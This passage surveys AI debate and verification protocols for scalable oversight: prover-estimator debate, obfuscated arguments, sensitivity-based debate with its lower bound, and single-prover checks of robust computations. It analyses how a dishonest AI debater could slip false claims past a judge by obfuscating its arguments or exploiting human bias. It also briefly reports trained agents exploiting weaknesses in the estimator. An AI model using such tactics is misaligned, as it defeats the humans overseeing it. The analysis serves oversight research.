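This affects the halving method for long computations. Each split of a transcript is a conjunction, since Alice claims that both halves are correct. So ρ = 2, and for a transcript of T steps it takes d = log₂ T rounds to get down to one step. Multiplying the factor for every round gives

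$$\rho^d = 2^{\log_2 T} = T.$$

For a transcript of about a million steps, ρ is 2 and d is 20 when Alice splits it in half each round, so ρ^d is about a million. Splitting it into 32 parts at a time takes four rounds, but ρ rises to 32, and 32⁴ equals 2²⁰. No matter how Alice divides a conjunction, ρ^d is the number of steps in the full argument, so stability provides no savings.

A verdict that a conjunction is false is much easier for Alice to defend. If one of the subclaims is false, an error can overturn her verdict only if it covers that subclaim, so ρ is 1. The difficulty is in showing that a long argument has no mistakes.

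### What the theorem guarantees

The amounts are easiest to calculate if the stakes rise by a factor of ρ in each round. The human judgment then has weight 1, the consistency check just before it has weight 1/ρ, the one before that 1/ρ², and the initial reward 1/ρ^(d+1). Write G for this last number:

$$G = \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

Completeness means that an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least about G, whatever Bob does, if the right answer has an argument with stability parameter ρ at every level and she can answer all its subclaims.

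In the film example, d = 1 and ρ = 1.5, so G is about 0.444. Alice correctly says that the critics liked the film. These are her expected rewards if she always picks the review Bob is most wrong about:

| Bob's estimates | Initial reward | Consistency check | Human judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, 100% for each review | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 10% for the claim, 100% for each review | 0.044 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.644 |
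| 10% for the claim, 40% for each review | 0.044 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.644 |

In the second and third rows, Bob lies and does worse than if he had been honest. In the second, he lies about the film but tells the truth about the reviews, so he fails the consistency check. In the third, he keeps his estimates consistent by saying there is a 90% chance that two of the three reviews, chosen at random, are unfavourable. A person then reads one of them and finds that Bob's 40% was far too low.

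The same calculation works for any number of rounds. Let e_k be Bob's error on the claim k rounds from the end. Stability ensures that the consistency check for this claim earns Alice at least e_k − ρe_(k−1), before weighting. The weights of successive rounds differ by a factor of ρ, so the amount Bob saves in one round by shifting his error to the subclaims is exactly what he can lose in the next. When we add up the rounds, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving e_d/ρ^d. Alice's initial reward is (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1), so the total is never below G.

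The second half of the theorem, soundness, concerns any strategy Alice might use, honest or not. For every η above zero, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward to at most

$$G\cdot\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}] + \eta,$$

and he can compute this reply with a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{2q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where n is the length of the question and every gate may consult Alice's strategy. The average is over a distribution of questions. Soundness doesn't require stability, so Alice can't escape it by choosing a fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe.

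The two halves together imply that Alice should mostly tell the truth at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as possible. If she answers a fraction λ of the questions wrongly, Bob can limit her payoff to (1 − λ)G + η, whereas honesty would get her about G. So she has no reason to lie on more than a fraction η/G of the questions. To keep her error rate below 1%, η has to be below G/100. The bound is weaker if some questions have no stable argument or training only gets close to the equilibrium.

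### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

Soundness is the surprising half of the theorem, because Alice's subclaims may be too hard for Bob to settle. Suppose she presents a conjunction of 1,000 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Her intervals in the factoring example were similar. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false subclaim.

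Now Bob says that the main claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each having a 0.1% chance of being the one. Every random draw from these estimates contains one false subclaim, so the estimates pass the consistency check. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and dispute Bob's 99.9% probability that it is true. If she says the probability is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also averages to zero, so her obfuscated argument gains her nothing on average, and Bob doesn't have to find the error.

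A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates for a true conjunction, but an honest Alice would know that all 1,000 subclaims are true. She could say "too low" about any of them and be sure of gaining 0.001. The protocol still penalizes Bob's lie, but by so little that the penalty may be hard to notice during training.

For general arguments, the proof constructs Bob's estimates by repeatedly correcting them. He starts by giving every combination of answers to the subclaims the same probability. Suppose Alice tends to say "too low" about a certain kind of subclaim, and 80% of those subclaims are true although Bob gives them only a 50% probability. The proof can detect this error from her choices, and it raises his estimates for that kind of subclaim. Each correction brings his estimates measurably closer to the truth. After on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections, no simple test built from Alice's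 strategy can detect an average difference of δ or more between his estimates and the truth.

Alice's reward in a round is itself a test of this kind, because it depends on the subclaim she picks and the direction she predicts. Once no such test works, she can gain at most 2δ per round, plus δ from the initial reward, beyond what she earns for right answers. Over d rounds this totals (2d + 1)δ, which is η in the theorem.

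Bob's estimates can be far from the truth on any particular question, as long as Alice can't exploit the errors on average. If she could find the false subclaim among the 1,000, she could win almost 1 by disputing Bob's 99.9% estimate for it. But the corrected Bob can consult her strategy, so he could then find the false subclaim too.

Each correction compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute, so nobody can carry out this construction in practice. The proof shows that a fairly small circuit for Bob exists, but not that training would find it. In the comments on the post, the AISI researcher Jacob Pfau asked whether such an existence result might be too weak to matter in practice.

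### When the estimator is cheaper than the full argument

The guarantee is useful only if η is smaller than G, since otherwise Alice might earn as much by lying as by telling the truth. So η has to fall below about ρ^(−(d+1)). Bob's circuit grows with 1/η², which makes it grow like ρ^(2d) as the debate gets deeper. The full tree of subclaims has q^d leaves, and doubly-efficient debate would have to write them all out. Bob's circuit therefore grows more slowly than the tree only if

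$$\rho^2 < q.$$

This condition follows by arithmetic from the theorem's bounds. The paper doesn't state it, and a better proof might relax it. The condition fails for the halved transcript because ρ² is 4 and q is 2. The bound on Bob's circuit then grows like T², which is about 10¹² for a million steps, while checking every step would take only a million checks.

In the film example, ρ² is 2.25 and q is 3, so the condition just holds. The margin is wider if a claim is decided by a majority of nine subclaims and all nine are true. Changing the verdict then takes five errors, so ρ = 9/5 and ρ² = 3.24. But the bound on Bob's circuit also contains the factor q2^(2q), which is about 2.4 million when q is 9. If we set η equal to G and ignore constant factors and the length of the question, the bound first drops below the number of leaves at 22 levels, when the tree has about 10²¹ leaves.

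This factor grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims per claim. For a vote among 99 subclaims, two thirds of them true, ρ is only about 4, but 2^(2q) is about 4 × 10⁵⁹. The factor arises because the proof stores a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. Bob may often be able to describe his uncertainty more compactly, as he did with "exactly one is false", but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

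Deeper debates also weaken the training signal. With ρ = 1.8 and ten rounds, G is about 0.0016, while the final human judgment can vary by as much as a whole point. Even with an ideal Bob, developers would need at least hundreds of debates to detect that honesty is rewarded more.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had identified obfuscated arguments in the physics debates, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether such arguments are a problem for recursive oversight. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading".

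Her main reason was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that had led her to describe the problem. She had always regarded obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting all fragile arguments, but would then reject honest ones too. The protocol mainly improves soundness. Any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right, fails the protocol's stability condition.

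Barnes was commenting on the first version, whose condition excluded conjunctions. Under the corrected definition, conjunctions have a finite ρ, so the theorem covers them. But debating them requires so much computation that it has no advantage over checking everything, so her objection still applies. Irving agreed with her comment, and the post says that the work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

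She saw two ways in which recursive oversight might still work. One is that obfuscated arguments may be rare, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for whatever they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may know what a sentence means without having a short argument for it.

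She also hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would know where an error was. In the factoring example, the debaters could quickly spot a false lemma in the proof behind Bob's test, but not a false claim about one of Alice's intervals. If a judge could tell these situations apart, it could trust a long, fragile argument whose errors the debaters would be able to find. Prover-estimator debate doesn't attempt this, since it treats all arguments with the same ρ alike.

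Pfau viewed the soundness result more favourably, and suggested that it should change the minds of people who had not already seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. He also proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook proof of theorem X that the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can invent a different correct proof, so checking the logic isn't enough. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau thought it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

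### Evidence, knowledge and human bias

According to the post, a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge. The idea was to replace each such claim with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. The theorem behind this statement was in the first version of the paper but not in the revision.

Voting isn't enough under the corrected definition. Suppose a conjunction has q steps, each resting on three sound pieces of evidence, and a step counts as correct if at least two pieces support it. Bob can make two pieces fail together, so each vote has ρ = 1.5, as with the three film reviews. Any one failed vote ruins the conjunction, so the whole argument has ρ = 1.5q. To do better, we would have to rule out correlated errors, and Brown-Cohen and Irving doubt that a person could accurately judge whether several pieces of evidence are independent.

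Alice also has to know the answers to her own subclaims. Irving explained in the comments that the stability requirement would otherwise be trivial to meet. A standard algebraic method can rewrite a problem so that a great many separate checks bear on the answer, which would supply plenty of evidence to vote on. But an AI system that could solve the original problem might be unable to work out the result of any of those checks.

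Bob, in turn, needs access to whatever Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theorem assumes the two share the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model. He thought letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context would help keep them equal. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer a debate in ways Bob can't defend against.

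Another reader asked about human bias. Suppose people rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can word them to exploit this bias. Bob must then either predict the biased judgment, which may be inconsistent with his other estimates, or give his honest estimate and lose when the person disagrees. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem. A biased judge could give unsafe answers even after examining the whole tree, and the debate would only reach those answers faster. He was particularly concerned about plans to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

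Even with an unbiased judge, the guarantee holds on average across questions, not for every question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which Brown-Cohen also co-wrote, lists this as a weakness. The other weakness it lists is the kind of equilibrium, in which Bob's winning reply depends on Alice's strategy, possibly in a complicated way. Each time training changes Alice, Bob may have to learn a new reply, and if he lags behind, Alice can earn more than the theorem allows. The paper therefore looks for a protocol in which Bob has one strategy that works well against every Alice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report that agents trained on prover-estimator games settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited weaknesses in the estimator.

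## Sensitivity-based debate and its matching lower bound

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026 by Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, gives a debate protocol in which Bob doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. In each round, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors or picks one of her subclaims at random, and the debate continues with that subclaim. He can calculate the odds for his random choice from the structure of her argument, even if he doesn't know which subclaims are true. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better.

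### One round of the debate

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule that turns the answers to q subclaims into a verdict on a claim. They also agree on the number of rounds, d, and on a limit, ρ, for the sensitivity of Alice's arguments. Alice answers the main question, and each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If the rule doesn't turn her answers into the verdict she has already given, she loses.
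2. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, and it becomes the current claim.

After d rounds, a person judges the claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and otherwise Bob wins.

In the paper's example, an AI agent has finished a social science research project, and Alice defends its claim that a statistical assumption is justified. The debaters and the judge agree to accept the claim if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is sound and supports the assumption. The judge may not have time to read 99 papers but can assess one.

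The guarantee depends on the rule being valid. If most sound papers could support a bad assumption, Alice could answer every subclaim honestly and still win with a false conclusion. The rule can also reject any split that people can't easily confirm is valid. Alice loses if it does, so she has a reason to use splits that people can follow.

### Weights on errors and weights on checks

Bob measures sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, the same quantity as the stability parameter in prover-estimator debate. He calculates it at the answers Alice gives, since he may not know the true ones. As before, a set B of subclaims is sensitive if reversing all the answers in B would change the verdict. Two linear programs give the same value:

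$$\max_{w\ge 0}\Bigl\{\sum_B w_B:\ \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{for all } i\Bigr\}=\min_{t\ge 0}\Bigl\{\sum_i t_i:\ \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{for all } B\Bigr\}.$$

The program on the left is the earlier definition, with a weight on each sensitive set. The program on the right is its *dual*. It puts a weight t_i on each subclaim, and every sensitive set must have a total weight of at least 1. The first sum can never exceed the second, because

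$$\sum_B w_B\le\sum_B w_B\sum_{i\in B}t_i=\sum_i t_i\sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le\sum_i t_i,$$

and a standard theorem about linear programs shows that the best values are equal.

Bob picks subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose Alice's verdict on the current claim is false. Reversing exactly the answers she got wrong would change her verdict to the true one, so those subclaims form a sensitive set and their total weight is at least 1. If she passed the sensitivity check, the sum of all the weights is at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim she got wrong with probability at least 1/ρ.

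For the three favourable film reviews, the best dual weights are ½ each, which total 1.5, so Bob picks each review with probability 1/3. If the critics actually disliked the film, Alice is wrong about at least two reviews, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 2/3.

The judge can also use the weights to check an objection from Bob. Bob can prove that an argument is too sensitive by listing weights w_B that add up to more than ρ, and Alice can refute a false objection by listing weights t_i that add up to at most ρ. But there can be almost 2^q sensitive sets, so solving the programs directly is practical only when q is small or the rule has a simple form, as a vote does.

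Complexity theorists already used the dual to measure how much reading it takes to check an untrusted claim. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits Aaronson with a related measure, *randomised certificate complexity*, the smallest expected number of queries a randomised verifier needs. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) proves that the two measures differ by at most a constant factor.

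### Wide and narrow majorities

Suppose Alice says that k of n papers support the assumption, where n is odd and k is a majority. To overturn the verdict, at least k − (n − 1)/2 of those k papers must fail to support it. By symmetry, Bob's best choice is to pick one of the k papers at random, and the sensitivity is

$$\frac{k}{k-(n-1)/2}.$$

He ignores the papers that Alice says don't support her, because errors there could only have helped her case. For 99 papers, the formula gives:

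| Papers claimed in favour | Lies needed for a false verdict | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

If Alice claims two thirds of the papers in a large literature, she must lie about at least a sixth of all the papers to get a false verdict. That is at least a quarter of the papers she claims, so checking one of them at random finds a lie with probability at least 1/4, and the sensitivity is 4. If she claims only 50 of 99, a single flawed paper among the 50 would overturn the verdict, and Bob must check all 50 to be sure of catching a lie.

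With ρ set to 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers. If the literature is split 50 to 49, an honest Alice loses unless she can find a different argument. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, since an argument that depends on one uncertain human judgment deserves suspicion, but it means the protocol can reject true conclusions. A developer could raise ρ to 50 to accept the argument, but Bob would then need many more checks.

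### Three subclaims at each of ten levels

Suppose every claim splits into three subclaims and the majority decides. Alice always says that two are true and one is false. Changing either of the two "true" answers would flip the majority, so the sensitivity is 2, and Bob picks one of those two subclaims at random. After ten rounds there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible questions for the judge. If Alice's main answer is false, Bob's random path ends at a false answer with probability at least 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

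A single debate will usually miss the lie, so Bob has to repeat the debate. Running about 4,700 debates gives a 99% chance of catching the lie, and running about 11,200 reduces the chance of missing it to 1 in 59,049. In general, on the order of ρ^d log n debates are enough to make the chance of missing the lie smaller than any chosen power of 1/n, where n is the length of the question. In each debate, Alice has to answer only 30 subclaims, although the full tree contains 88,573 claims.

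Bob could run thousands of debates against copies of Alice, using a model to predict how a person would answer at the end of each one. He would then show a person only a debate in which the prediction contradicted Alice.

The comparison with 59,049 questions slightly overstates debate's advantage, because a judge working alone could also skip some of them. For example, once the judge finds that two subclaims are true, the third doesn't matter. *Improved bounds for the randomized decision tree complexity of recursive majority* (Magniez, Nayak and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised method that never errs and, at ten levels, reads about 17,200 answers on average. It also proves that any method with an error rate of at most 1% needs at least about 6,200 answers in the worst case.

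Judging every claim at the bottom of the tree is a better way to check this particular argument than random sampling. Alice's answer rests on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such claims. If her answer is false, at least one of them is false, and a person who judged them all would be certain to find it. Sampling is much more useful when each majority covers many subclaims. Suppose each claim splits into 99 subclaims, Alice says that 66 are true, and there are three levels. The tree then has 970,299 questions at the bottom. Proving her answer directly would require judging at least 50³ = 125,000 of them, but about 270 random debates would catch a lie with 99% probability.

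### Honest play against any opponent

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim in the debate and has an argument whose sensitivity is at most ρ at every level. She wins because her answers are consistent, pass Bob's check, and match the final human judgment. If Alice lies, Bob's sampling catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each debate, whatever her strategy. Bob therefore doesn't need to study her strategy, and he can use the same method after training has changed her.

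Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning that it is best against every opponent. For Bob, this is true only of the repeated debate, and only up to a small probability of failure. In a single debate, if Bob knew that Alice always lies about the first paper, he would do better by checking that paper. With enough repetitions, an honest Bob wins almost every time, so no other strategy can do noticeably better. Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob's reply is tailored to one particular Alice.

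The new guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the older one holds only on average. In the July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the same four researchers and two co-authors wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Three months later, the new protocol gave a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems.

Sampling also takes less work than prover-estimator debate. By the earlier calculation, prover-estimator debate saves work only if ρ² is below q, while the condition for sampling is only that ρ is below q. In the ten-level example, ρ² is 4 and q is 3, so prover-estimator debate would save nothing. Neither protocol helps with long conjunctions such as mathematical proofs, for which ρ equals q, so Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate applies to sampling too.

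The guarantee assumes that a person always gives the same, correct answer to a question, a strong assumption for a protocol designed around uncertain human judgments. If people misjudge 1% of questions at random, an honest Alice is almost certain to lose at least one of 4,700 debates, so a developer would have to judge Alice by how often she loses. In the ten-level example, an honest Alice would lose 1% of her debates and a careful liar about 1.1%. Telling the two apart with 99% reliability takes about 245,000 debates, more than the number of questions in the tree. Putting each question to several people would reduce this noise but require more human work.

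### Why about ρ^d queries are necessary

Li and colleagues prove their lower bound for a fixed tree of subclaims in which every question at the bottom is different and the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker. This checker sees the whole tree, can exchange any number of messages with Alice, and can put m questions to the human-judgment oracle. If its error rate is at most ε for every possible pattern of human answers, then

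$$m\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^{d}.$$

The proof constructs a lie that the checker will probably miss. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers are sound and the checker reads ten papers. The probabilities that it reads each of the 50 add up to at most ten, so there is at least one among them that it reads with probability at most 1/5. Now suppose this paper is flawed, but Alice says exactly what she would have said if it were sound. The correct verdict has changed, but in at least 80% of debates the checker sees no difference.

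For other rules, we use the weights w_B to find such a lie. If we draw a sensitive set with probability proportional to its weight, each subclaim belongs to it with probability at most 1/ρ. On average, at most m/ρ of the checker's m queries then fall in the set. For at least one sensitive set, the expected number of queries is no higher than this average, so the checker queries a subclaim in that set with probability at most m/ρ.

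In a tree with d levels, we apply this argument at the top to find a sensitive set of subclaims that the checker rarely investigates. We then find another such set within each of those subclaims, and continue down to the human questions. Each new set receives at most 1/ρ of the attention given to the subclaim above it, and these factors multiply across levels. Reversing the answers to the selected human questions therefore reverses the verdict at the top, but the checker asks one of those questions with probability at most m/ρ^d.

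An accurate checker must accept Alice's answer with probability at least 1 − ε when it is true and at most ε when it is false, so these probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2ε. But the checker behaves the same way in both cases until it asks a reversed question, so with m queries the probabilities can differ by at most m/ρ^d. Therefore m must be at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d. At ten levels with ρ = 2 and an error rate of 1%, the checker needs at least 1,004 queries, and random sampling uses about 4,700. For a fixed error rate, the two query counts differ only by a constant factor.

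The growth with ρ^d was already known in another form. Gilmer and colleagues had studied how fractional block sensitivity multiplies when one function's output becomes an input to another, and their theory gives the same bound for a randomised checker whose bottom-level answers are independent. The debate theorem shows explicitly how little the checker can learn, even if it chooses each query based on the earlier answers from Alice and the oracle. The bound is *instance-wise*, meaning that it holds for every tree that satisfies the conditions, whereas a worst-case bound might hold only for a few unusually hard trees.

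### What the bound rules out

The theorem rules out any protocol that settles the ten-level argument with 500 oracle queries and a 1% error rate, if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgments only by asking and every pattern of answers is possible. Extra computation or a longer exchange with Alice wouldn't help them.

The bound covers Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it doesn't rule out protocols with very little human work. In doubly-efficient debate, a person answers only one question, but the debaters must work through all 59,049. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads. A circuit of 118,096 gates can evaluate the ten-level tree, so under their circuit protocol the judge reads 20 bits. Bob still has to find the faulty gate for the judge to check, and the lower bound limits how few queries he can use to find it.

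Li and colleagues summarise their result more broadly, as showing that no protocol for this class of problems can do better with only black-box queries. But their proof fixes Alice's argument, and she may know a less sensitive one for the same conclusion, which would take fewer queries to debate. Bob may also have evidence that lies outside the tree. In the factoring example, Alice's claims that no interval contains a factor form a highly sensitive conjunction, but Bob can use a fast test to show that the number is composite, without any human answers. To apply here, the proof would have to reverse the answers for some intervals while leaving everything else the same, which is arithmetically impossible.

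The bound applies to Alice too, because working out an answer alone is one way of checking it. If she can reliably answer such a question after far fewer than ρ^d queries, she must be relying on regularities in human judgments that the theorem doesn't assume.

### Regularities in human judgment

A protocol could get around the bound by exploiting such regularities. In the simplest case, different questions share an answer. If the debaters and the judge knew that a study's soundness depended only on which of 200 laboratories carried it out, 200 queries would settle all 59,049 questions in the ten-level tree. A rule that held for only most studies would be much less useful, because a dishonest Alice could build her argument from the exceptions. Algebraic structure could also help. If human answers followed a low-degree polynomial, for example, some answers would constrain others.

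*How to Avoid Debate* requires a computation to be robust to errors, but this does not avoid the bound, because robustness implies low sensitivity. If changing fewer than 5% of the answers can never change the result, every sensitive set contains at least 5% of them. Li and colleagues point out that equal weights on all the answers then satisfy the dual program. The total weight here is 20, so the sensitivity is at most 20 however many answers there are.

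Another possibility is to use the code of human judgment instead of treating it as a black box. The proof that a single prover can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE uses the code of the computation in question, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment. A developer could substitute a model trained to predict human answers, since its weights can be read. But the protocol would then guarantee the right answer based on the model's predictions, even where those predictions are wrong.

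Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, so Li and colleagues also ask whether he could exploit limits on what she can compute. The lower-bound proof gives some reason for doubt, because the lying Alice in it has an easy task. She only says what an honest Alice would say if a few of the human answers were different. An Alice who was sincerely mistaken about those answers would behave the same way.

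## Verification with a single untrusted prover

Every debate protocol relies on an opponent to expose lies, so if both debaters are trying to get a false claim accepted, nobody disputes it. A developer who trusts none of the available models would prefer a protocol in which a single prover argues for its answer and the judge catches its lies unaided. For ordinary computations, a judge can verify any PSPACE computation with one prover (IP = PSPACE) and any NEXP computation with two provers who can't communicate (MIP = NEXP). But neither theorem relativises, so neither carries over to computations that consult human judgment.

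### Why the classical proofs fail

The proof of IP = PSPACE turns logic into arithmetic. The formula F from the first section has four satisfying assignments. The polynomial

$$p(x,y,z)=(x+y-xy)\,\bigl(1-xy(1-z)\bigr)\,\bigl(1-x(1-y)z\bigr)$$

equals 1 when an assignment satisfies F and 0 when it doesn't. To prove that there are four, the prover first sends the number of satisfying assignments as a function of x, which is g(x) = 2 + x − x². The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4, picks a random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = −18. The prover now has to show that p(5, y, z), added up over the four settings of y and z, equals −18. Two more rounds replace y and z with random numbers in the same way, and the judge then computes p at the three random numbers without help.

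A prover who claimed five assignments would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three values of x. If the judge picks x at random from a million numbers, the false claim therefore almost certainly leads to another false claim in the next round. The judge detects the final false claim by doing its own computation.

Suppose a person's answer replaces the last bracket of F, so that the formula is true only if the person finds a plan with features x, y and z acceptable. The person can judge a plan with x = 1, but x = 5 doesn't describe any plan. The judge could extend the person's answers to other numbers by fitting a polynomial to them, but this can require an answer for every possible plan: eight questions here, and 2³⁰⁰ for plans with 300 features. Guan and colleagues note that both theorems do hold if all parties can also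 query such a polynomial.

### Why no other proof works for every oracle

No proof technique lets a single prover efficiently establish every true claim about an oracle. Suppose the oracle is a person who finds at most one setting of 30 switches acceptable, and the prover claims that the person finds none acceptable. If a known formula determined which settings were acceptable, the prover could use the counting method to show that there are zero. When the person decides, a lying prover can say the same things an honest one would say if no acceptable setting existed. The judge can detect the lie only by asking the person about the acceptable setting, and a million questions have less than one chance in a thousand of including it. In a debate, the opponent would name the setting, and the judge would need to ask the person only about that one.

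Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that this kind of limit remains even if the lying prover has only polynomial time. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the intuition is that the judge has to check every oracle answer when the output depends on all of them. Suppose a safety report is sound only if people would approve each of its 1,000 calculations. To defend a report with one bad calculation, a prover can run the honest prover's program and change that one answer. This takes no more computation than being honest, so cryptography doesn't help, because it protects only against provers with limited computing power. To catch the bad calculation 99% of the time, the judge has to check 990 of the 1,000.

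Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of AISI concluded in 2025 that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This is right for a protocol as a whole if the task depends on human judgment. But most steps in such a task may be ordinary computation, which a protocol can verify with classical proofs. The single-prover protocols below do this, and need people for only a sample of the human judgments.

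### Checking a random sample of answers

In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation. They call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output.

For example, suppose a model has translated 1,000 sentences, and it passes a test if people would call more than half of the translations adequate. If only 400 are adequate, a prover who claims that the model passed must lie about at least 101 of them. The judge can pick sentences at random and ask a person about each. As in random testing, if more than a fraction ε of the prover's answers are false, q checks miss all of them with probability at most

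$$(1-\varepsilon)^q.$$

At 10% robustness, 44 checks bring the judge's chance of missing a flaw below 1%, even if the argument has a billion sentences. At 1% robustness, the judge needs 459 checks.

The prover has to settle on all 1,000 answers before the judge picks any. Otherwise it could answer truthfully about the sentences the judge chose and lie about the total. The judge may not have time to read the whole list, so the prover can fix its answers with a *hash tree* instead. It feeds the answers in pairs into a hash function, which outputs a short code for each pair, then combines the codes in pairs until one is left, and sends that code to the judge. To reveal one of a million answers later, the prover sends it with about 20 of the intermediate codes. Changing an answer without changing the final code would require finding two inputs with the same output, which is infeasible for a good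 hash function. The prover can then use a method Joe Kilian published in 1992 to show that the hidden list leads the computation to accept.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

A hash tree protects only against provers that can't break the hash function, but Chen, Kalai and Xi also give protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. These use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the judge checks a claim about a long list by reading only a few entries. The judge may accept a list that is almost right, but robustness makes these small errors harmless.

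This kind of proof assumes that the list is already written down, but here the prover supplies entries on request. This difference is not a problem if every question is known in advance, as in the translation test. The judge can ask a person to confirm each answer, and an ordinary interactive proof can confirm that each question is the one the computation produces. Only one version of each entry passes both checks, so the prover cannot adapt its entries to the judge's requests.

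The difficulty arises when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose people first mark the ambiguous passages in a contract of 1,000 passages, and the tenth follow-up question is about the tenth ambiguous passage. Removing one early mark shifts every later follow-up question by one, so the choice of questions isn't robust even if the final verdict is. A proof of proximity shows only that the follow-up questions came from some list of marks close to the true one. If 100 of the 1,000 marks may differ, there are more than 10¹³⁹ such lists, and the prover could choose among them after learning which entries the judge wants to read.

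The remedy is to have the prover send a *checksum*, or summary, of each list at the start. Suppose there are seven yes-or-no questions. We write the numbers of the questions answered yes in binary and add them without carrying, so that yes to questions 3 and 5 gives 011 + 101 = 110. If two different lists each have at most one wrong answer, they differ from each other in one or two places, and their checksums differ. So at most one list with no more than one wrong answer matches a given checksum. In the full protocol, checksums based on error-correcting codes do the same for lists with more wrong answers.

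The prover then has to show in each proof of proximity that its lists match the checksums. This ties the prover to one list of marks, which determines the follow-up questions, and the argument continues level by level. The committed lists can still contain a few false answers, but these can't change the verdict if their number is within the robustness limit.

### What the protocols cost

Let ℓ be the number of oracle answers in the computation, d the number of levels of questions, D the length of the longest chain of steps, and n the length of the input. In the first two protocols, a false claim succeeds with probability at most 2^(−σ). Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and the length of each question, the costs are:

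| Setting | Sound against | Oracle questions | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions known in advance | any prover | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, d levels of questions | any prover | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with a hash tree | polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | polynomial-time provers | 1 | n |

In the first two rows, the judge asks few questions, but its running time contains the term εℓD. At 10% robustness, this term grows in proportion to the total number of answers. A judge can reduce it by setting ε below the error rate the computation can tolerate, since a computation that tolerates 10% errors also tolerates 0.1%. For a million answers, ε = 0.1% makes both εℓ and 1/ε equal to 1,000. The judge's program then runs faster, but people have to answer a hundred times as many questions as at 10%.

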